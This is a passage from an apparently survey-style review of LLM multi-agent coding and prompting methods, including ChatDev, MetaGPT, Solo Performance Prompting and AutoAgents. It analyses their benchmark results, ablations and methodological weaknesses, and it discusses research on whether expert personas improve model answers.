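By contrast, ChatDev's scores on SRDD look high with the same model. In *ChatDev 2.0*, Yao, Lai and colleagues (2026) reran the original system with GPT-4o and found a completeness of 0.967 and an executability of 0.838. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the gap between their scores does not exactly measure what SRDD misses. But requiring code to run and contain no placeholders is clearly a much lower standard than requiring it to do what the user asked.

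The rerun also suggests that the ablation in the 2024 paper may apply less to GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5, completeness was 0.56, and code completion, which fills empty functions, contributed more than any later step. GPT-4o left placeholders in very few finished programs. If it also leaves few in its first drafts, a separate conversation to fill them would contribute much less.

### Generating the phases for each task

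ChatDev follows the same phases for every software project. In *Think-on-Process*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), including Chen Qian of ChatDev, argue that this is too rigid. Their system uses a model to generate a sequence of phases for each task, which ChatDev's agents then carry out. The choice and order of phases vary by task, but the agents' roles stay fixed.

The model receives the task, explanations of the available phases and some example sequences. It might propose design, coding and testing, or go straight to coding. ChatDev builds the software, and the system records whether it compiles. Since a good sequence can fail by bad luck and a poor one can succeed, the system retries some sequences. It chooses them by the score

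1 − Q(i)/N(i) + C × √(ln N / N(i)),

where N(i) is the number of times the system has tried sequence i, Q(i) is the number of successes, N is the total number of trials and C is a constant, normally 1. The score favours sequences that often fail or have had few trials. For instance, suppose there have been 65 trials in total. A sequence with 6 successes in 14 trials scores about 1.12, and one with 21 successes in 30 trials scores about 0.67, so the system retries the first.

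The system then discards sequences with a success rate below 30%. A process-mining algorithm, which reconstructs a general procedure from records of individual cases, combines the rest into one flow chart. Another step turns the chart into a written description, which the model receives as guidance for later tasks.

To test the guidance, Lin and colleagues drew 200 tasks from each of SRDD's five categories. With GPT-3.5, the share of programs that compiled rose by an average of 32 percentage points across the categories. For games it rose from 30% to 67%, and for education from 18% to 46%. With GPT-4, the share was at most 56% in any category without the guidance and between 78% and 85% with it.

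These gains show that a record of successful sequences helps a model plan new ones. They do not show that generated phases work better than fixed ones, because the experiment compared the guided generator only with the same generator without guidance, not with ChatDev's fixed chain. In Qian and colleagues' own test with GPT-3.5, 88% of the fixed chain's programs ran, more than in the best category here. This hints that generated phases may not be better, but the two experiments may have used different samples and checks.

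Other results suggest that variety helped little. Lin and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Success was highest at zero, where the generated sequences differed least from a default sequence of 14 phases written by the researchers. Filtering cut the flow chart from 20 phases, including invented ones such as "UsernameSet", to 14, in line with the researchers' own list. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from steering the model back to a sensible human procedure.

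ChatDev's developers have since worked on both fixed and adaptive coordination. Their system Puppeteer trains an orchestrator to choose the next agent, while ChatDev 2.0 lets users draw a team's workflow without writing code. Yao and colleagues rebuilt the original chat chain in ChatDev 2.0 as a chart with 26 components and 54 connections. Users still have to write the agents' roles and prompts by hand.

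## How MetaGPT makes fixed job roles exchange documents

ChatDev's pairs of agents can lose details, such as the choice of a library, when they pass on only their conclusions. MetaGPT has similar roles, but its agents converse very little. Instead, they write documents with required sections, as departments in an engineering company might.

### Errors that grow along a chain

Hong and colleagues attribute many failures of earlier systems to "cascading hallucinations", which occur when designers simply connect several models in a row. One model omits or invents something, and the next builds on the text as if it were correct. For example, a description of a game might mention a high score without stating whether it should be saved when the player closes the game. The programmer keeps the score only in memory, and the tester, who sees only the code, finds nothing wrong.

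Reliable handovers matter more in longer chains because the risk of loss compounds. Five agents in a row have four handovers. If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each one intact, it has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of surviving all four. At 99% per handover, that chance rises to about 96%. The 95% and 99% figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that no agent repairs an earlier loss.

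MetaGPT's documents are meant to make each handover between roles more reliable, and running the code is meant to expose any errors that remain.

### One request, five documents

MetaGPT takes its sequence of documents from the standard operating procedures of software companies. Each role waits for one kind of document and produces the next.

| Role | Waits for | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document |
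| Architect | The requirements document | A system design with a list of files and two diagrams |
| Project manager | The system design | A list of tasks, one for each file |
| Engineer | The task list | The code |
| Quality assurance (QA) engineer | The code | Tests and reports of errors |

In an early version of the paper, Hong and colleagues trace a one-line request for 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together. The product manager expanded the request into a requirements document. The paper's sample document for such a game has three goals, five short statements of what a player would want, a comparison of seven existing 2048 games and a ranked list of requirements. The user had asked for none of these details, so a model made the first design decisions, as with CAMEL's task specifier.

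The architect chose Pygame for the graphics and SQLite, a small database, to keep the high score after the player closed the game. Both choices went into the design document, whereas ChatDev's pair lost this kind of detail. The architect also listed seven files, three of them for tests, and drew one diagram of the program's parts and another of the order in which they call each other.

The project manager then wrote a line on what each file should contain and put the files in order. A section called "Shared Knowledge" listed which class (a named unit of code) belonged in which file, so that the engineer could refer to the game logic by the right name when writing the graphics. In another section, "Anything UNCLEAR", the project manager noted that nobody had defined where the program starts. A reviewer sends such a document back for revision until satisfied with it.

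The engineer wrote the files one at a time. By then the run had cost $1.118, and Hong and colleagues describe the result as free of errors on the first try. This may have been a lucky run, because in the same version of the paper, the 2048 game appears in a table of results for seven tasks with only the grade for code that runs but may not do what the user expected.

The trace ends before the QA engineer starts work. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), the QA engineer in the original code watches for the engineer's output, then writes tests, runs them and debugs errors for a limited number of rounds.

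Some details seem to get lost even though the roles exchange documents. The sample requirements include difficulty levels, but no file description in the project manager's list mentions them, although the two samples may come from different runs. The mismatch is larger in the final paper's worked example, where the request is for a drawing app but the requirements and the design describe a colour meter. This could be an editing mistake in the paper. If it happened in a real run, the required sections would not have prevented it, since a document about the wrong product can have every section filled in.

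### How the procedure becomes prompts

MetaGPT's procedure consists of prompts and some ordinary code. Each role starts from a sentence with blanks for a job title, a name, a goal and constraints. The engineer's goal is to write elegant and efficient code, and its constraints include following PEP 8, the usual style guide for Python.

Each thing a role does is a separate "action" with its own prompt. The prompt for writing requirements lists the sections the answer must contain and the format of each. MetaGPT then extracts these sections and stores them as structured data, and it can retry a failed action. Some actions come with tools, such as web search for the product manager.

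The document template defines MetaGPT's product manager much more than the job title does. The template contains the designers' knowledge of what the document should cover, and it would work just as well in the prompt of an agent with no title.

A drawback of templates is that a model will fill in every section, whether or not the task needs it. One user in the paper asked for a small tool to manage customer records and said to keep it concise and not over-designed. The tool needed no corrections, but its 73 lines of code came with 261 lines of documents. Over 70 tasks, the average project had about 192 lines of code and 240 lines of documents.

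### A shared pool of messages

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents through a shared pool rather than writing to each other directly. Each agent publishes its documents there and subscribes to the types its role needs, an arrangement programmers call publish-subscribe. If five roles all communicated directly, they would need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 channels, one for each pair. A pool needs only five links, one for each role. Ten roles would need 45 direct channels but only ten links to a pool.

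Subscriptions reduce how much each agent reads by filtering out documents its role does not need. Without them, each agent would still receive everything the other four wrote, even with fewer links. The pool also keeps early documents available, so the project manager can consult the requirements as well as the design.

An agent acts only when a document of the right type arrives. This rule sets the order of work, so no orchestrator has to decide who goes next. It also prevents the endless exchange of goodbyes seen in CAMEL, because an agent that receives no new document has nothing to reply to.

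The rule makes it hard to correct an early mistake that a later agent discovers. Suppose the engineer finds that the architect's chosen library can't do what the design requires. The architect is waiting for requirements documents, so a message about failing code does not restart its work, and the engineer can only work around the problem.

### Running the code before handing it on

The final version of MetaGPT adds what Hong and colleagues call executable feedback:

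1. The engineer writes code that follows the requirements and the design.
2. It writes unit tests, which are short programs that check one part of the code, and runs them.
3. If the tests pass, it goes on to the next task.
4. If they fail, it uses the error messages and its record of earlier attempts to debug the code, then runs the tests again, with at most three retries.

This feedback comes from running the code, so it can contain information that no agent had. If a missing import causes a crash, the model can use that information, whereas a reviewer on the same model can only reread the code.

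However, the engineer writes both the code and the tests, so it can make the same mistake in both. In the game 2048, a tile formed by a merge cannot merge again in the same move, so a row of 2, 2 and 4 should become 4 and 4. An engineer that overlooked this rule might write code that turns the row into a single 8, along with a test that expects an 8.

### What the scores owe to roles and to running code

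With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the HumanEval problems and 87.7% of the MBPP problems on the first submission. Executable feedback contributed 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points to these scores, or about seven of the 164 HumanEval problems and 23 of the 427 MBPP problems.

In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues describe MetaGPT's HumanEval result as a 28.2% relative improvement over GPT-4, a figure that assumes GPT-4 alone scores 67%. That baseline is probably too low, because in the appendix to their paper, plain GPT-4 scored about 81% once a simple program extracted the code from its replies. MetaGPT without executable feedback scored less than one point higher, a difference of about one problem.

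On HumanEval, then, the roles and documents seem to have added almost nothing to what a single call could achieve. This is unsurprising, because each problem already specifies what one small function should do, which leaves a product manager and an architect very little to decide.

The benchmark has also become too easy to distinguish between good systems. *Meta-Agent* (2026), which builds a team from a task description, scored 99.4% on HumanEval and 89.6% on MBPP using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

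Hong and colleagues built a more suitable test, SoftwareDev, with 70 requests for whole programs, such as a Snake game and a weather dashboard. They graded executability from 1 (the code fails) to 4 (it works flawlessly) and counted the corrections a person had to make. Executable feedback mainly saved people work. It reduced manual corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 per project, but raised the average grade only from 3.67 to 3.75.

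For the version without feedback, the appendix gives an average grade of 3.36 over all 70 tasks, lower than the 3.67 in the main comparison, which seems to use a smaller selection. It also gives an average of 0.51 corrections, but that figure leaves out the projects that failed. The corrections people made were often simple, such as supplying a missing image file, changing the version of a library or adding a missing main function.

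Two later studies separate the effects of planning and running code more clearly. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani, 2025) compared role-based workflows, built from an analyst, a coder and a tester, against a debugger that runs the code and inspects its variables, using 19 models and two versions of HumanEval. Debugging alone generally beat the role-based workflows. Adding an analyst to the debugger raised mean accuracy by 0.68%, which was not statistically significant, and adding the tester as well lowered accuracy for most models.

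*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026), a follow-up with GPT-4o and its smaller version, found that adding an analyst also made the code longer. With GPT-4o, the median solution grew from five lines to eight, with no gain in accuracy. Asked to return the largest number in a list, the smaller model used Python's built-in function when it had no analyst, but wrote ten lines with type checks and a loop when it had one.

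Ashrafi's tester only reads the code, much like ChatDev's reviewer, so the result does not apply to a QA engineer that runs the code. The study's overview of other systems also wrongly lists MetaGPT as having no repair step based on running code.

Plans appear to be more useful in large projects. *ReCodeAgent*, a system from 2026, translates whole code repositories from one programming language to another. Without its planning agent, its test results fell by 25.3%, because the translating agent no longer had a set order to work in and often repeated itself. Removing the agent that runs the tests lowered the results by 30.3%.

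### Removing roles one at a time

Hong and colleagues tested the roles more directly on two games, Brick Breaker and Gomoku. They started with all four roles, from product manager to engineer, then removed some. The early version of the paper has separate results for each game, and the costs and revisions below are averages of the two.

| Roles | Cost | Revisions | Brick Breaker | Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
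| Engineer alone | $0.915 | 10 | Failed | Failed |
| Engineer and product manager | $1.059 | 6.5 | Ran | Ran |
| The same two and a project manager | $1.248 | 3.5 | Ran | Ran |
| The same two and an architect | $1.252 | 4 | Mostly as expected | Ran |
| All four | $1.385 | 2.5 | Flawless | Mostly as expected |

The full team of four roles produced much better programs than the engineer alone and needed a quarter as many revisions, but cost about 51% more. The final paper gives an average executability of 1.0 for the engineer alone and 4.0 for the full team. A score of 4.0 would mean that both games were flawless, but the team's separate grades for them in the early version average only 3.5. The early version's costs and revision counts match the final paper's averages, so new runs are unlikely to explain the difference.

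Two games are too few to rank the roles. Adding a project manager to the first two roles reduced the average number of revisions by three, and adding an architect instead reduced it by two and a half, but the team with the architect got a better grade on Brick Breaker. In the early version's experiments, the researchers generated each project only once, so a second run could easily change differences this small.

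As in ChatDev's ablation, removing a role removes more than a job title. Removing the architect, for example, also removes the design document, the two diagrams and a round of model calls. The engineer who worked alone had to write a whole program from one sentence, without a written plan. Hong and colleagues did not run a useful control, in which one agent would write the requirements, design, task list and code in turn, using MetaGPT's templates. If that agent did as well as the team, the documents would explain the improvement, not the separate roles.

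The ablation does not include the QA engineer, so it does not show whether adding a separate tester helps when the engineer already tests the code.

Of the three ingredients, running the code has the clearest support, because Hong and colleagues tested the same team with and without it. The ablation suggests that written plans help with programs of several files, but it can't separate their effect from that of the extra computation. There is no evidence on whether the job titles help.

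### What a fixed procedure cannot handle

A document can preserve a decision only if it states the decision clearly. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, tested this weakness in MetaGPT and two similar systems. They reworded problems that a system had solved, trying to keep their meaning, and searched for wordings on which it failed ten times in a row. People checked 500 of the rewordings and found that 99.2% kept the original meaning.

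With GPT-4o, the share of MBPP problems that MetaGPT solved within ten attempts fell from 69.8% to 60.9%. On CoderEval, which uses functions from real projects, it fell from 46.0% to 33.3%. These drops are for the most damaging wording a search could find, so ordinary users would see smaller losses.

The researchers then examined 150 failures from the three systems. In 113 of them, or 75.3%, the plan was logically correct but the coder misread it or missed something the plan left vague. Only 23 came from a faulty plan. One task was to "remove all duplicates", meaning any number that occurs more than once should be removed completely. The plan repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each number.

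To reduce these failures, Lyu and colleagues generated several wordings of each request and added an agent between the planner and the coder. This agent explains the terms and special cases in the plan, then checks the code against the plan. Together, the two measures fixed between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures. A stricter template, such as one that requires an example for every rule, might achieve some of the same effect without another agent.

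Some problems can't be fixed by any template. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT sometimes refers to images and sounds that do not exist, and none of its five roles produces them. In the early comparison of seven tasks, MetaGPT failed completely on a Flappy Bird game and a tank battle, both of which depend on fast interaction with a player. A person can see on the screen that the bird falls too quickly, but a unit test will detect this only if someone wrote it to check the bird's speed.

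The designer also has to foresee which jobs a task needs. To use MetaGPT for a legal analysis, someone would have to write new roles, templates and subscriptions. Even on programming problems, choosing roles for each task may help a little. The system described in *MetaGen* (2026) does this, and its HumanEval score fell from 95.1% to 92.1% when it had to use a fixed set of roles. Hong and colleagues listed "automatic agent orchestration" among their plans in 2024, and MetaGPT's developers later built AFlow.

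## How Solo Performance Prompting lets one model invent its own personas

MetaGPT's designers had to decide in advance which roles a task would need. Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), which appeared a month before MetaGPT, leaves that decision to the model. The model reads the task, lists personas who might help, writes a discussion among them and finishes with an answer. One model writes all of this as a single piece of text, so SPP is a prompting method rather than a team of agents.

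Wang and colleagues designed SPP mainly to reduce factual hallucination. Chain-of-thought prompting already improved reasoning but did little to correct a model's factual errors. They also wanted the benefits of a discussion without having to run several agents, such as CAMEL's fixed pair.

### Three steps in one output

In the paper's main example, a user wants a story that combines the game *The Legend of Zelda*, the Harry Potter films and the albums of the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou. Among other things, the story has to mention the last song on Chou's second album. When GPT-4 answered directly, it left out required information and got facts wrong. With SPP, it went through three steps:

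1. **Identify personas.** The model lists the participants. One is always "AI Assistant (you)", who leads the discussion. The others depend on the task, and here they included a Jay Chou fan.
2. **Brainstorm.** Before any draft exists, the model writes a contribution for each of the other participants. In the fan's lines, it named the song as "An Jing" ("Silence").
3. **Draft and revise.** In the voice of the AI Assistant, the model writes a story. It then writes feedback from the others, such as the fan's check that the song appears in the story, and revises until no participant objects.

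Wang and colleagues write the procedure as

y = M(p ‖ x ‖ z_p ‖ {z_b} ‖ {z_s, z_f}),

where M is the model, ‖ joins pieces of text, p is the prompt and x is the task. The model itself writes everything after x: the list of participants (z_p), their brainstorming remarks (z_b), and the rounds of drafts (z_s) and feedback (z_f). The answer y is the end of the same text. CAMEL's formula needed two functions, U and A, because its two agents have different system prompts. SPP needs only one.

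The personas therefore share one context and have no channel for messages. This rules out some coordination failures, such as losing a detail in a handover, because every contribution follows all the earlier ones in the same text. But no persona can independently check another's work, and the Jay Chou fan can't look anything up. If the model gets the song wrong, it will probably write the wrong song into the fan's brainstorming remarks and approve it in the fan's feedback.

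SPP takes less computation than a conversation between agents. The program sends one prompt, and the model keeps writing until it reaches an answer. In CAMEL, the model has to process the whole history again before each message.

### One prompt for every task

The prompt consists of a general instruction to identify participants and let them collaborate, two worked examples, and the task. Only the task and its required answer format change between prompts.

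One example is the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, here 6, 12, 1 and 1. The AI Assistant's first attempt comes to 36, the next uses a 4 that is not among the numbers, and another comes to 12. A "Math Expert" explains what is wrong each time and finally accepts 6 × (1 + 1) + 12. Its last check mistakenly says "12 + 12 = 12", although its verdict is correct.

The other example is a seven-line poem that explains quantum computers to a ten-year-old, with the first letters of the lines spelling CHATGPT. The personas are a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old. The child does not understand the word "perplex", so the AI Assistant rewrites the poem in simpler language. A persona can therefore represent the audience as well as an expert.

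Wang and colleagues call SPP zero-shot, a term that usually means prompting without examples, but their prompt contains two. Although neither example comes from the tasks they tested, both show how to write a draft, check it against each requirement and correct it. The standard and chain-of-thought prompts in their experiments contain no examples, so SPP's advantage over them may come partly from this demonstration. When the researchers removed the poem example from the prompt, scores fell on all three tasks, though SPP still did fairly well.

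### What GPT-4 gained

Wang and colleagues invented a task called Trivia Creative Writing, which the AutoAgents paper later used. The model has to write a short story that includes the answers to five or ten unrelated trivia questions. For instance, a story about Harry Potter might have to mention the prime minister who followed Arthur Balfour and the illness that killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. The researchers chose questions that a small open model had answered wrongly, and built 100 tasks with five questions and 100 with ten.

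The score is the share of questions whose correct answer an automatic text search finds in the output. The researchers did not score quality because they had found that even people struggled to say which of two stories was better. The score measures how many answers the model recalls and includes, rather than how often it hallucinates, so a story can contain invented facts and still get full marks if the required answers are there.

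In the second task, Codenames Collaborative, the model gives a one-word hint for some target words and then, in a separate call, has to find those words in a longer list. The score is the share of target words it finds. In one game, the targets were "kick" and "rope". With SPP the model chose the hint "jump" and found both words, while with chain-of-thought it chose "sport" and found only "kick". The third task consists of logic puzzles in which the model works out who lives in which house.

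| Task | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought | Self-Refine | SPP | SPP's gain over standard, in points | The same gain as a relative percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 5 questions | 74.6 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.9 | 5.3 | 7.1% |
| Trivia, 10 questions | 77.0 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 7.7 | 10.0% |
| Codenames | 75.4 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 79.0 | 3.6 | 4.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 10.6 | 18.5% |

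Wang and colleagues emphasise the relative percentages, which look larger because they divide each gain by the standard prompt's score. In absolute terms, SPP gets about 77 more answers right out of 1,000 on the ten-question stories. On the logic puzzles, chain-of-thought achieves most of the gain over the standard prompt without personas, scoring within 2.5 points of SPP, or five puzzles out of 200.

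In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer without using personas. It takes three times as many model calls as SPP but helped only on the logic puzzles, so an extra round of feedback alone does not explain SPP's results. On Codenames it made results worse, because the model tended to change answers that were already good.

According to the paper's appendix, all the prompting methods did about equally well when a story needed the answer to only one trivia question. SPP's advantage appeared only when the model had to keep track of several questions while writing a story. If calling on a film expert gave the model better access to its knowledge of films, SPP should have helped with one question too. This suggests that SPP helps mainly by making the model deal with each question before it starts to write.

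SPP brought no such gains with GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-13b-chat, a small open model from Meta. Llama often listed sensible participants and then stopped, as if the user were meant to reply next. Wang and colleagues say the ability to benefit from several personas emerges only in models as capable as GPT-4, and compare this to children beginning to role-play at two or three. They also mention a simpler explanation, that SPP needs a model that can follow long instructions. When Llama stopped early, it failed to carry out the procedure, so those cases are little evidence of whether the personas would have helped.

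### Generated personas against a fixed expert

To test whether the personas had to fit the task, Wang and colleagues built a version of SPP with two fixed personas, "AI Assistant" and "Expert". SPP with generated personas did better on average on every task. The researchers conclude that specific personas chosen for the task work better than general ones, and give examples in which a "Film Expert" or "Sports Enthusiast" answered correctly where the plain "Expert" was wrong.

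However, the fixed version often stopped before it reached an answer, which the researchers call early termination. In one Codenames task, the output ended after the Expert's advice, before the AI Assistant had made its choice. SPP with generated personas never stopped early on GPT-4.

Most of the early stops occurred when the researchers added a system message, "You are an AI assistant that helps people find information." They ran every method once with this message and once without it, and their main results are the averages of the two runs. The separate results for the trivia stories look quite different:

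| Setting | Standard prompt | Fixed pair | Generated personas | Unfinished outputs of the fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, with system message | 75.6 | 66.1 | 80.0 | 18 of 100 |
| 5 questions, without it | 73.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 0 of 100 |
| 10 questions, with system message | 77.2 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 16 of 100 |
| 10 questions, without it | 76.8 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 1 of 100 |

Without the message, the fixed pair almost equalled the generated personas on five questions, gaining 6.0 points over the standard prompt compared with SPP's 6.2. On ten questions, it gained 4.5 points compared with SPP's 7.4. A rough correction for the runs with the message gives a similar result. If unfinished outputs scored zero, the finished ones averaged about 80.6 on five questions and 83.9 on ten, close to SPP's 80.0 and 85.2.

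Most of the apparent advantage of generated personas on this task therefore came from a formatting failure in the fixed version. The remaining gap of one to three points on ten questions is plausible, because a separate persona for each subject should help most when the list of unrelated questions is long.

The problem was even worse on Codenames, where the fixed version stopped early in 37 of 50 tasks with the system message and in 4 of 50 without it. Removing the message did not help on the logic puzzles, where the fixed version left 11 of 200 unfinished with it and 15 without it. At SPP's accuracy, that many unfinished puzzles would lower the score by about four or five points.

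The researchers do not explain why only the fixed version had this problem with GPT-4. Perhaps a conversation between an AI assistant and one other speaker looks too much like an ordinary chat, in which the model stops to let the user reply.

The comparison also changes more than the personas' names. The fixed version's prompt merges the poet, the computer scientist and the child into one "Expert", who explains quantum computing but soon afterwards does not know the word "perplex". This makes the example of an expert confusing, and the prompt no longer has an example of more than two participants working together. A cleaner test would keep the same number of participants and give them neutral names such as "Participant 1".

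In another version of SPP, the model wrote a short profile of each persona before the discussion. This follows ExpertPrompting, a 2023 method in which a model first describes a suitable expert and then answers with that description in its prompt. The profiles did not improve the average trivia scores, which were 79.1 with profiles and 79.9 without them on five questions, and 83.0 with and 84.7 without on ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the name of a specific persona may already be enough to bring out the relevant knowledge, but the results are equally consistent with descriptions of expertise having little effect.

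### SPP on other tasks

Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, tested SPP and ExpertPrompting with GPT-4 on eight tasks, most of them quite different from the three that Wang and colleagues used. They ran ExpertPrompting in two versions, one with a single general description for all tasks and the other with a new description for each question.

| Task | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought | General expert | Expert written for the question | SPP |
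|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 91.6 |
| Writing a sonnet | 62.0 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 54.8 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 57.7 |

SPP's average is three points above the standard prompt's but below chain-of-thought's. Nearly all of the gain comes from the Game of 24, and SPP's original prompt contains a worked example of that game. If Suzgun and Kalai used the prompt unchanged, SPP had a considerable advantage on that task. On the other seven tasks, SPP averages 62.4 and the standard prompt 62.2, because a large loss in chess cancels out the gains in arithmetic and poetry.

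On average, an expert persona written for each question did no better than no persona, and did worse than a general expert persona. The question-specific persona helped with sonnets, but so did every other method in the table.

Suzgun and Kalai attribute part of SPP's weakness to the fact that its personas share one text. A persona that checks a draft has all the reasoning behind it as context, and language models tend to stick to their mistakes. In their method, meta-prompting, GPT-4 acts as a conductor that writes instructions for an expert. A separate call to GPT-4 then answers with only those instructions as input, which they call "fresh eyes".

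The evidence that separate contexts help comes mostly from chess. Meta-prompting solved 57.2% of the chess problems without running any code, more than three times SPP's share. On the six tasks other than chess and the Game of 24, meta-prompting averaged 70.5 and SPP averaged 70.0. A separate context may matter most when a wrong answer looks convincing and is hard to check, as a chess move can be. Meta-prompting also makes several calls per problem, so the extra computation may explain part of its success.

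### Whether naming an expert improves answers

SPP changes many things at once, so it is a poor test of whether the name of an expert matters. Several studies have tested this directly by asking a model the same questions with and without a persona.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* found no overall benefit from personas. It also tested whether the persona's field mattered, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from law to physics. Of its 162 personas, 112 were occupations. An occupation that suited the subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than one from another field.

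Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a lot. But with 162 attempts at a question that usually has four options, even random guesses would almost always include the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that the right persona draws out hidden knowledge. A useful method has to choose the persona in advance, as SPP does, and this study's automatic methods failed at that.

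Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made factual answers worse. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3 instead of one. The researchers suggest that a persona may push the model towards following instructions and away from recalling what it learned in training, but they did not test this explanation directly.

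There is also evidence in favour of personas that a model generates for each question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks, including the type of logic puzzle used to test SPP. They compared fixed experts, such as "expert in math", with experts that a separate model, Gemma-2-27B, generated after reading each question. The generated experts had three levels of specificity. For a mathematics question, they might be an expert in mathematics, real analysis, or the properties of the ceiling function.

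Generated experts significantly improved performance overall, especially the more specialised ones, while the gain from fixed experts was not significant. Each step towards a more specialised expert added about 0.8 percentage points. Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks with experts of medium detail, but with the most specialised experts Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

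A generated name may help by identifying the question's topic rather than by conferring expertise. "Expert in the properties of the ceiling function" points the model to the relevant mathematics, which Gemma has already identified. A plain hint, such as "this question is about the ceiling function", might be just as useful, but the study did not test one. It also found that larger models benefited more from the generated experts, so the effect cannot be explained solely by small models getting help from a bigger one.

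These tests used open models, many of them small, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Still, the effects were small and could improve or worsen performance, which gives little support to SPP's premise that a suitable persona helps a model use knowledge it would otherwise fail to use.

### What personas can change without adding knowledge

A persona changes what a model writes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more between the personas than between the wordings, so the effect is more than sensitivity to small changes in a prompt.

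Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended answers out of ten. Expert personas raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered it by 0.65 for programming. The researchers attribute the gains to better format and tone. In one example, the model was asked to write an email to a supervisor and produced a vague note. When given a writer persona, it included a subject line and three specific questions, and the grade rose from 7 to 9.

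Such a style improves answers to some questions but not others. Expert roles suit requests for advice, but in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, answers without a role were better for explaining concepts in finance, law, science and technology, where brevity and plain language matter more.

Personas can also improve coverage, because the list of participants in SPP works much like a checklist. A music fan, a film expert and a historian each need something to contribute, so the model has to address each subject before it drafts the story. This fits the finding that SPP made no difference with one trivia question but helped with five or ten. A prompt that told the model to answer every question before writing the story might work just as well. The chain-of-thought prompt did not test this, because it asked only for a plan, which GPT-4 could write reasonably well without answering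 any of the questions.

The third possible benefit is self-checking. A model that has to write a critic's lines is more likely to write down an objection than one that continues its own argument. Research on reasoning models supports this and suggests that the critic does not need a name. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined how DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model worked on 8,262 problems. Their reasoning traces contained far more questions, changes of viewpoint and disagreements than the answers of ordinary chat models, even after the researchers controlled for length.

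No one had prompted the model to hold a discussion. Kim and colleagues used another language model to analyse the notes, and it identified seven distinct voices in one attempt to rewrite a sentence. One of them objected whenever a new version changed the meaning. The number of voices depends partly on interpretation. On transcripts of real debates that didn't name the speakers, the same method assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, but only 69% when there were four.

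The researchers then tested whether this conversational style makes a difference. They used a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and the Countdown game, which is like the Game of 24 but has a different target each time. They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its results and abandoned failed approaches more often.

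SPP probably wouldn't help a reasoning model as much as it helped GPT-4, because such a model already does much of the checking that SPP's prompt asks for. Hu and colleagues' results support this. In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona they tried improved the grades for reasoning, programming and science, whatever its expertise. They think the extra text in the prompt triggered longer reasoning, in which case the persona's expertise mattered little.

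Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. By step 120, its notes contained two voices that referred to themselves as "we". A copy first trained on dialogues between named personas improved faster than one first trained on solutions in a single voice, with 38% against 28% correct at step 40. The dialogues combined personas with turn-taking, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The model without this preparation eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, and by then it had developed much of the same questioning and disagreement by itself.

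## How AutoAgents drafts a team and a plan for each task

SPP lets a model choose its own personas, but they all share one text, and the method doesn't check whether the model has chosen well. AutoAgents, which appeared two months later, turns the generated experts into separate agents. Before they start work, other agents review the team and its plan for missing experts, duplicate roles, and steps that depend on information no earlier step produces.

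### Drafting a team and a plan

Three agents with fixed prompts carry out the drafting stage:

1. The Planner reads the task and proposes a team of agents and a numbered plan.
2. The Agent Observer checks whether each agent's specification is complete and suits the task, and whether any roles are missing or redundant. The Planner then revises the team.
3. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent, an expected output and the inputs it needs, and that the steps together complete the task. The Planner then revises the plan.
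4. The second and third steps repeat until the observers have no more suggestions, for at most three rounds.

AutoAgents matches each step's output to the next step's input. This serves the same purpose as MetaGPT's documents, but the Planner determines for each task what one agent must pass to the next.

The paper illustrates the observers' effect with a request for a Tetris game in Python. The Planner produced only programmers without the observers, but added experts in game design, user interfaces and testing when it had their feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude that discussion between the Planner and the observers is crucial for a sensible team. However, they compare only the lists of roles, not the games, so the example doesn't show that the larger team wrote a better program.

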